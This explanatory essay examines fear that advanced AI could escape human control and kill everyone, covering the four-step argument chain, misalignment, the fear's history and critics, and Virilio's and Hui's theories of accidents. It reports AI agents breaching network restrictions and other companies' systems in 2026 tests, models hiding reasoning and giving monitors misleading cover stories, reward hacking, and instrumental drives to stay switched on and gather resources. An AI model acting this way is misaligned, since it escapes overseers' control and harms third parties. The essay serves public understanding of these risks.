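# The fear that advanced AI could escape human control and wipe out humanity

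## What exactly is feared?

Some AI researchers, company leaders and philosophers fear that humans could accidentally lose control of an advanced artificial intelligence, and that everyone on Earth could die as a result. Novelists wrote about this danger before the technology existed, and the computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good later gave their own warnings. Today the fear concerns machine-learning systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from rules written by a programmer.

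The fear comes apart into four claims:

1. Developers will build very capable machine-learning systems.
2. One or more of these systems will act against their developers' intentions.
3. People will fail to stop them.
4. Everyone will die.

All four links have to hold. A person can expect powerful systems that misbehave and still think that people would switch them off in time, or that some people would survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a study of how such a disaster could unfold or stall, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that each link needs its own argument. A system that outperforms experts at mathematics is evidence that capable AI is coming, but not that a disaster would wipe out a scattered human population.

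The chance that all four claims are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Someone who gives each step 60 percent gets 13 percent for the whole, while someone who gives each step 80 percent gets 41 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion.

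### How a machine-learning system gets its behaviour

An ordinary program follows rules that people wrote. A bank's software blocks an overdraft because a programmer included that rule, and anyone who wonders why can read the code.

A machine-learning model has no such line to read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a model in stages. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection has a number, its "weight", that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples. A language model is usually trained to predict the next bit of text, and whenever its prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce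 the error. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Developers then prepare the base model for use through post-training. They train it on examples of the answers they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well by adjusting the model's weights to make similar outputs more likely. The score can come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

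Developers choose an AI system's training data and rewards, but its behaviour comes from the weights that training adjusts. They work this way because it succeeds at tasks where hand-written rules did badly, such as translation and recognising images and speech. But they cannot fully predict how the system will behave, and its inner workings remain poorly understood.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can arise when the reward used in training is a poor stand-in for the real aim. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at being correct. Scoring well on a measure while missing its point is called reward hacking. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from good examples.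 Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, where the coin always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still get around the level, but it was pursuing a goal that nobody had chosen.

A model by itself takes in text, puts out text and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called "scaffolding", that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a command line or a memory file. A user sets a task. The model proposes a step, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. This loop may run many times before a person looks at it. A mistake can now be a wrong command on a live computer rather than just a wrong sentence on a screen, and the damage depends heavily on which systems the agent can reach and what it has permission to do there.

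### Accidents, misuse and harm without a culprit

In this subject, an accident is serious harm that nobody intended. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member expert body set up by the UN General Assembly, describes a recent example in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody died, and no human directed the individual steps.

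Misuse differs from loss of control because a person intends the harm, and the AI may be working as designed. Criminal groups already use AI in cyberattacks, and the graver worry is that a novice could build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

Harm can also grow out of competition or institutions, with no culprit and perhaps no faulty system. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in *TASRA* (2023), sort the large-scale risks of AI by whose actions cause them, and they illustrate this kind with the "flash crash" of 2010. Trading algorithms from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People then stepped in and reversed the damage. Critch and Russell also tell a fictional story in which every step makes business sense to whoever takes it, but people fail to reverse the damage. Companies automate one function after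 another to keep up with their rivals, until the automated firms trade mainly among themselves and use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

Real events do not always fit just one of these categories. Competition may help cause an accident if a company in a hurry skimps on safeguards. Loss of control could itself be a case of misuse if someone deliberately instructed a system to undermine human control. In the OpenAI case, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about models. The two readings are compatible, since an agent can pursue the wrong goal inside a badly secured test, and the panel also concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The disagreement matters most for the remedy, because the panel's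 reading leads towards better training methods and the critics' towards corporate liability.

An AI would not have to hate people to become dangerous in this way. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that popular stories in which the AI wakes up, resents its makers and turns on them add assumptions the danger doesn't require. If an agent has a long task to finish, being switched off would stop it from finishing, and more computing power would help. Staying on and acquiring resources are therefore useful steps towards a great many goals, including mundane ones, and a system that selects its actions by how well they serve the task could take these steps without any ill will. A chess program likewise takes its opponent's queen because doing so helps it win. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument is conditional. Whether a given system behaves like this depends on how it was made and what constrains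 it, so it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power.

Similarly, the fear does not depend on AI being conscious. When Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that could let an AI system undermine control, they define each by its observable effects. Deception, for example, means systematically producing false beliefs in others, which a system can do whether or not it is conscious.

The absence of malice also makes the last claim in the chain, that everyone would die, harder to establish. Without hatred as a motive to hunt down the last survivors, a machine would have to kill everyone as a side effect or as a means to something else, and anyone who predicts extinction needs to explain how that would happen.

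### Three endings that share a name

Extinction means the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that killed billions but left scattered survivors would not count.

Unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but permanently destroys their capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. A long dark age does not qualify if recovery remains possible afterwards. Recovery does not have to bring back today's institutions and technologies.

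In permanent disempowerment, humans survive and may even be comfortable, but they permanently lose any real say over their future. This can happen without a disaster. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems that seem to decide better, each time for sensible reasons, until people can no longer realistically take those decisions back. Delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people often delegate and keep the power to change their minds.

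Philosophers group all three under "existential catastrophe". Each needs its own evidence, and where people survive, permanence is the hardest thing to show. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk of reaching one of these outcomes through a disaster as p × (1 − Q), where p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three. They add a separate term for existential outcomes that arrive without such a disaster, such as gradual disempowerment. They put no numbers into the formula, but it helps expose a common mistake, in which a speaker argues for a high p and lets the audience assume that Q is zero.

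Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people use "AI doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two experts can therefore give the same probability of doom when one means extinction and the other means a future in which billions of people are still alive.

The phrase "loss of control" also varies in meaning. In its plain sense, it means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system whose actions matter. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the competing definitions and found no consensus, so they proposed a scale based on how severe an event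 is and how hard it is to interrupt. It runs from "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but can still be contained with difficulty, to "strict" loss of control, which covers maximally severe and permanent events such as human extinction. The scale is useful for sorting incidents, but its top level combines the third and fourth claims of the chain, and much of the argument is about whether people who had lost control of an AI system would then die.

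### Who holds the fear, and who does not

In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By late 2026 some of the loudest warnings came from inside the companies. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had gone public days after OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders described AI as entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. CBS News (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that one Anthropic employee had resigned over similar concerns. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #86* that in November more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners, signed a statement on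 the severe risks of Anthropic's work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, takes the danger seriously but calls any estimate of its probability a wild guess. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy thinks catastrophe is close to certain.

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field and the founder of AMI Labs, also thinks any estimate is a wild guess, and considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some other sceptics argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Tucker and colleagues object instead that talk of uncontrollable machines draws attention away from the companies that deploy them.

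Bengio and colleagues were definite in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control in their demanding sense. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. On longer tasks they failed, lost track of their progress or could not cope with unexpected obstacles. Nor could models reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power, which a system would need to copy itself elsewhere.

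That judgement rested on evidence from before December 2025, and the same report noted that the length of tasks agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. In September 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, gave a darker assessment in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had the wrong goal, the ability to act on it, and a setting that allowed it to do so. Bengio said that a real system had met all three conditions at once in the OpenAI case. People stopped those agents, so the episode fell short of the Safety Report's definition. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay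 controllable.

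## Why did the fear return when powerful AI became believable again?

People have warned about machines taking over for more than 160 years, and for most of that time hardly anyone treated the idea as more than a story. A popular explanation of what changed runs as follows:

1. People seriously fear a catastrophe only when they can believe in its cause.
2. Powerful AI became hard to believe in during the "AI winters", two periods when research disappointed its backers and funding dried up. It became believable again in the 2010s, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to succeed.
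3. So the fear faded, and then it came back.

According to Scribner, AI doomsday fears had existed for years and broke into the mainstream as the technology became more powerful and more a part of people's lives. If this explanation is right, the fear should have risen and fallen with the reputation of AI research, and for part of the history it did.

### Butler, Turing, Wiener and Good

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines". Butler had read Darwin, and he treated machines as a new kind of life, bred by people and evolving far faster than animals or plants. The most advanced machines he knew were steam engines and watches, but he concluded that humans were creating their own successors and, perhaps half in jest, called for war to the death against every machine.

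In a 1951 talk in Manchester, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) pairs Turing with Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

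I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 about an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. He was hopeful then, and opened his paper by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. In 1998, as James Barrat recounts in *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

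AI already had plenty of credibility in the 1960s, but the fear did not spread to the public. The American military was paying generously for the research, and in 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Only a few mathematicians worried about losing control of AI, while most people who worried about computers were concerned about their jobs. The popular explanation is therefore incomplete, because a believable cause is at best necessary for the fear to spread, not sufficient. One thing missing in 1965 may have been anything a layperson could see, since Simon's programs proved theorems in logic on computers that almost nobody had ever used.

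### The people who worried through the winters

The first winter began in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI researchers had not delivered what they promised, and the government then withdrew support from most of the universities working on AI. American funders cut back too. In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist by following hundreds of hand-written rules. In 1987 the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed, and the second winter began.

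Hardly anyone in authority worried about AI takeover in those years. *The Terminator* filled cinemas in 1984, but people can enjoy a film about killer robots without believing it could happen. The boom in expert systems didn't alarm the public either. This is a second case that doesn't fit the explanation well, but it is a less serious one, because a program that diagnoses blood infections from a list of rules doesn't look like a rival to humanity.

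A few people remained seriously worried. In 1993, when AI's reputation was near its lowest, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named physical extinction as one possible outcome. He based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on what AI programs could do. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, because their products might be able to copy themselves.

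Also in 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, but he changed course when he became convinced that it would be deadly unless someone first worked out how to make it safe. A small community of programmers, bloggers and philosophers, including Nick Bostrom at Oxford, grew around the institute. They refined the arguments over the following decade, while AI researchers took little notice.

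So the fear could arise even when powerful AI did not seem credible. Butler, Vinge and Yudkowsky reached it by extrapolating a trend or reasoning from first principles, regardless of what the machines of their day could do. The credibility of powerful AI is a much better explanation for when other people began to listen to them.

The popular explanation leaves out that some of the people who feared powerful AI helped to build it. Their fear helped to create the companies whose products later made it believable. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the founders of DeepMind in 2010, met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and co-founded OpenAI later that year. Former OpenAI staff who wanted more attention to safety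 started Anthropic in 2021.

### From a photo contest to two open letters

In 2012 a neural network built by Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Technology companies then began hiring deep-learning researchers in large numbers.

Public warnings from famous people followed in 2014. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. The businessman Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared building it to summoning a demon (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The systems of 2014 could label photographs and play old video games, but none could hold a sensible conversation. Still, continued progress toward powerful AI had become believable, and Bostrom's book argued at length about where it would lead.

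OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months anyone with internet access could try the kind of AI that experts were talking about. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. Bareis and colleagues trace how quickly the idea then moved into politics. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety also helped draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made large developers liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

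Anthropic's chief executive thinks the alarm of 2023 came too early to be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" then because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He argues that researchers would have had nothing dangerous enough to study during it, and compares the attempt to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the fear went mainstream before the systems that might justify it existed. That fits the popular explanation fairly well, since its first premise is about what people can believe, and a fluent chatbot makes powerful AI much more believable whether or not the chatbot itself is dangerous.

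MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had kept up its warnings when machine learning could do very little. In *The Problem* (2024), its staff cite machine learning as the reason for urgency. They write that recent progress in the field seems to have brought AI with the full range of human abilities "within reach", and that they would be uncomfortable ruling out an AI more capable than any human within a year or two.

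### July to November 2026

The latest wave of fear began in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to ABC News, some observers say people had switched off some of the guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

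Senior people at OpenAI spoke first. In an interview that Scribner quotes, Altman said that the models were becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published an essay titled *An Alien Mind* (2026). In it he recalls a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw early results from models trained to reason at length. They stayed at the office trying to absorb the thought that they would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves. The passages that alarmed readers were about the near future, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of them in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*. Based on internal results, Pachocki expected that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He added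 that an AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass them all.

Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years working on pre-training there and at OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". VandeHei and Allen collected replies from two colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

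Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman joined the call, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents in the Hugging Face case had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", which would be far more dangerous if they were more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Newspapers conflated this claim with Hubinger's, but it is much smaller, because a ruined internet would be a disaster that people could recover from.

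The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that the warnings drew attention in China, where policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theory journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. 青原 wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. Good had used the phrase "intelligence explosion" 61 years earlier, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, according to jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

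It is unclear how significant the essay is. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst cited by jacquesthibs, considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the warning is a single sentence in a long text about deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons, export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries. The author did not ask anyone to slow down, and some readers may read the piece as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

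*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Mills's sources described systems that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and said that some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house, and some wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. The sources are anonymous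 and outsiders cannot inspect the models, so the report is better evidence of what employees believe than of what the models can do.

### Are the companies selling something?

Many people think the fear's return has little to do with powerful AI becoming believable. VandeHei and Allen report critics' claim that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations, by making their products seem more powerful, and to attract regulation that would favour the leading firms.

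Some of the timing supports the critics. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, noticed that Pachocki's call for restraint appeared on the same day that OpenAI publicised its agents' output of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. A writer at Quartz interpreted an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a positioning statement; the essay mentions a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" twelve times. By late November Anthropic had also sold shares to the public, so its leaders had a reason to impress investors.

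But by several accounts, staff are more alarmed in private than their employers are in public, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express fear privately. Mills's sources were more alarmed than the official statements suggested, and several employees told her that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. VandeHei and Allen heard much the same over months of conversations with dozens of insiders, though they concede that outsiders cannot validate warnings this vague. Coxon also quit his job and said publicly that his employer was behaving irresponsibly, which is hard to explain as promotion.

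Marketing also can't explain the warnings from Turing and Wiener, who had no AI company, or the one in a *Qiushi* essay. The Chinese author did have other interests. The essay argues at length for international cooperation on China's terms and against American export controls, and a danger that no country can handle alone helps that case. Self-interest probably shapes how each party words its warning and which remedy it prefers. Amodei, for instance, presents Anthropic as the company that has sought a middle way between recklessness and abstention. But a firm can profit from a fear that its staff sincerely hold, so the profit doesn't show that the fear is fake.

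### Is it an ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the fear to a family of beliefs they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements share members and a vision of a vast technological future, with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, in which superhuman AI brings either utopia or ruin. As a result, they say, believers put large sums into both building such AI and addressing its feared dangers, while the people harmed by today's systems get little attention.

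Much of this account is right about the quiet decades between Vinge's talk and Bostrom's book, when the people who kept the fear going were largely transhumanists, rationalists and, later, effective altruists. It explains less about the years since 2022, when the fear spread to people with no stake in that vision, including a Communist Party theorist in Beijing.

Bareis and colleagues make a related criticism that does not depend on who belongs to which movement. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. In several papers, the danger depended on machines becoming conscious. Few discussed the infrastructure, companies and politics that any such future would require. Bareis and colleagues borrow the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's idea that such speculation shortens the conditional. A writer begins with "if AI becomes uncontrollable"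 and is soon discussing what to do about it, as though someone had established the "if". They describe this bad habit fairly, but they ran their search in September 2024, so they could not consider work on the incidents of 2026, and a danger can be real even if the literature on it is weak. Part of their criticism also does not apply to versions of the fear that do not require conscious machines.

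In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) draws a different conclusion from the charge of ideology. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. He argues that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Gebru and Torres see the ideology as a reason to distrust talk of extinction, while Hendrycks sees it as a reason to worry more, because the people with the strange beliefs are building the machines. Evidence of an ideology does not by itself show which conclusion is right.

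### Money and headlines

Fear of extinction also benefits people who do not build AI. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015, and other wealthy donors later paid for a profession of researchers and advocates. Bareis and colleagues argue that predictions of doom work much like hype, because they are dramatic, suggest that time is running out, and appeal to journalists. They add that influential figures in Silicon Valley gain attention, political power and venture capital by repeating alarming claims about what AI can do.

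The coverage of September 2026 shows how news reporting amplifies and oversimplifies a warning. The opening sentence of Maxwell's (2026) *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* reports that Hubinger considered current risks low, but the headline omits this. Tom's Hardware compared his estimate with the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. Such coverage probably explains why the public heard far more about extinction than about botnets.

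Journalists' appetite for doom does not explain why the wave came when it did, because they had the same appetite in 2019, when Bostrom's book was already five years old. In 2026 they had break-ins to report that the companies themselves had confirmed. Donations helped the worried community grow, but they are small compared with what investors spend on making AI more powerful, so if money determined beliefs, people in the field would be much less worried.

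### What a revival says about the danger

None of these explanations settles whether the fear is justified. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. A person may believe a bridge is unsafe because an engineer inspected it or because a fortune-teller said so, but the source of the belief doesn't affect whether the bridge is safe. Similarly, during the AI winters, Lighthill's criticisms reduced AI's funding and prestige. People stopped worrying about Good's machine because they no longer expected it to be built, although nobody had shown that it would be safe.

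The cause of a belief still matters when the belief is used as evidence. People's fear isn't evidence about AI if they would have become just as frightened whatever it could do. But if they became frightened because they saw what AI could do, then what they saw is worth examining. It bears most directly on the first claim in the chain, that developers will build very capable systems.

There is now strong evidence that powerful AI is possible. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by 2026 AI models wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly produce a sensible line of code. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. Simon had no comparable evidence for his 1965 prediction. In 1990 people could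 reasonably dismiss the fear on the grounds that capable AI was a fantasy, but they no longer can.

How much progress in AI raises the probability of the whole chain depends on the other three claims. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 30 percent chance of capable AI and, if it arrives, a 5 percent chance that the other three claims are all true. The sceptic's estimate for the whole chain is then 1.5 percent. If progress in AI raises the first number to 90 percent, the estimate triples to 4.5 percent. But it can't pass 5 percent unless the sceptic also finds the other claims more likely.

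Greater capability may well also change people's chances of stopping a misbehaving system. A more capable agent should be harder to contain, but it could also help defenders. Mowshowitz reads Pachocki as saying that defence against other people's AI is now the main argument for making AI more powerful. So news of a stronger model should change the later estimates too, but not by a fixed amount, and in principle it could lower them.

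The fear among insiders is separate evidence and harder to weigh. Insiders have seen models that outsiders have not, which is a good reason to listen to them. But they are also an unusual sample, because worried people founded Anthropic, and a company with that history tends to attract others who share the worry. Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned could mean that those who know most worry most, or that the earliest recruits joined because they were already afraid. If someone had recorded what these employees believed when they were hired, comparing that with what they believe now would distinguish the two explanations. A researcher who became frightened after working with the models is a much better witness than one who arrived frightened, and a count of worried staff does not distinguish between them.

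## What is a "general accident", and could computation cause one?

Theories of accidents offer reasons for the fear that do not depend on who holds it. The broadest comes from Paul Virilio (1932–2018), a French urbanist and philosopher who wrote about speed for most of his career. He expected faster and more connected technology to end in a "general accident", or "integral accident", which would happen everywhere at once because everything is connected. He had computer networks and financial markets in mind, so applying the idea to modern AI requires extending his argument.

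### The ship and the shipwreck

Virilio (2008) writes in *Pure War* that "the invention of the boat was the invention of shipwrecks", and that the locomotive likewise brought the derailment. Nobody could be shipwrecked before there were boats, so whoever built the first one also created a new kind of disaster. In his 1986 essay *The Museum of Accidents*, Virilio complains that people hide the accidents that come with every invention. A new science museum was about to open in Paris, weeks after the space shuttle Challenger exploded, and he wanted a museum that would exhibit breakdowns as well as engines.

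The theory rests on two terms from Aristotle, substance and accident. A substance is something that exists in its own right, such as a man or a horse. An accident is something that is true of a substance but need not be, such as a man's being pale. Aristotle also used the word for chance events, such as finding treasure while digging a hole to plant a tree. He concluded that there could be no science of accidents, because science deals with what happens always or usually.

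Virilio reverses this ranking. He thinks the accident is becoming necessary and the substance relative and contingent. He also rejects Aristotle's conclusion that there can be no science of accidents, because engineers now study them systematically in simulators. He has a good point, since insurers can predict roughly how many cars will crash tomorrow even though nobody can predict which ones.

The word "necessary" is ambiguous, though. The invention of the ship necessarily made shipwrecks possible, but it doesn't follow that any given ship will sink, or that a disaster that has never happened must happen one day. If a technology has a 1 percent chance of disaster every year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent over a century and approaches certainty over many centuries. But if engineers halve the yearly risk every ten years, the chance that a disaster ever happens is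 only about 18 percent. Featherstone quotes a passage that shows Virilio knew accidents prompt people to invent safety systems, but Virilio never worked out how much difference those systems make.

### From one train to everywhere

Der Derian, who interviewed Virilio in 1997, records Virilio's view that the accidents of older technologies were local, while those of information technology would be global. A derailment, for example, happens in one place, and help can come from the next town. But a signal that crosses the world in a fraction of a second leaves nobody time to react, and a fault can travel wherever the signal goes.

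In a 1995 article, Virilio predicted a "generalized" accident that nobody had yet seen (Elon University preserves an extract). In 2003 he described it more fully in his second essay titled *The Museum of Accidents* (Virilio, 2006, in the English reprint), as an accident on a planetary scale that would draw many smaller disasters into a chain reaction.

Virilio kept changing his answer about what would happen in a general accident. In a 1994 interview with Wilson, *Cyberwar, God And Television*, he said the "big accident" would come on the day virtual reality became more powerful than reality, and added that this was "not the end of the world". After the Kosovo war of 1999, he told Armitage in *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space* that an atomic bomb causes a specific accident and an "information bomb" a global one. He compared the latter to what financiers call systemic risk, the danger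 that one failure brings down the whole system. Virilio (1998), in *La bombe informatique*, also warns of a collective blindness in which people can no longer tell facts from disinformation. These are very different events, and none of them would kill everyone.

His most frequent example was the stock market, where computers were already trading by themselves, but he told Der Derian that the analogy was "not sufficient".

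### Yuk Hui and the accident in which nothing breaks

In *Algorithmic Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher of technology Yuk Hui revises Virilio's theory. He too goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished two forms of chance. *Tuchē*, or luck, applies to beings who can make choices, as when a man goes to the market to shop and happens to meet someone who owes him money. *To automaton* covers things that happen by themselves, as when a stool falls over and lands on its feet.

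The second term, *automaton*, is the root of our word "automation", a connection Hui uses. In Plato's *Protagoras*, reason is a defence against luck, since people who measure and calculate leave less to fortune. People have since built their reasoning into machines and infrastructure, which now form a "second nature" around them. Hui claims that this second nature, though meant to keep luck out, produces a new kind of chance event.

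An ordinary rule can cause an algorithmic catastrophe. A programmer writes a rule that makes sense in every situation they can think of, and computers then apply it thousands of times a second, with nobody looking at each case. Eventually a situation arises that the programmer did not foresee, perhaps because other people's rules have created it. The computers apply the rule correctly, and the result is a disaster. An algorithmic catastrophe can therefore happen while every program is working, unlike a shipwreck, which happens because something has gone wrong with the ship or its crew.

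Hui may be closer to Virilio than this suggests. *Paul Virilio, 1932–2018*, an obituary in Radical Philosophy, attributes to Virilio the view that catastrophes come from technical success rather than failure. Virilio wrote that the real accident with Challenger was that such a patchwork of technologies had lifted off at all. But Virilio presents a paradox, while Hui proposes a mechanism that one can check against a case.

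Hui has also given a reason for optimism about learning machines. In a 2019 interview with Lovink, in *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he contrasted mechanical systems, which an unexpected event may wreck, with systems that feed their results back into themselves. He counted machine learning among the latter, which can absorb unexpected events and use them, as living things do. For example, a spam filter improves by retraining on the messages it missed. But this works only for mistakes that somebody notices and that don't destroy the filter or its users.

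### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Critch and Russell use the Flash Crash to illustrate harm without a culprit, and Hui also uses it as an example. The crash lasted about half an hour and makes a good test because regulators later reconstructed it almost second by second.

Investors were already nervous that day about bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments against a fall. E-minis are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm's algorithm sold at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went through.

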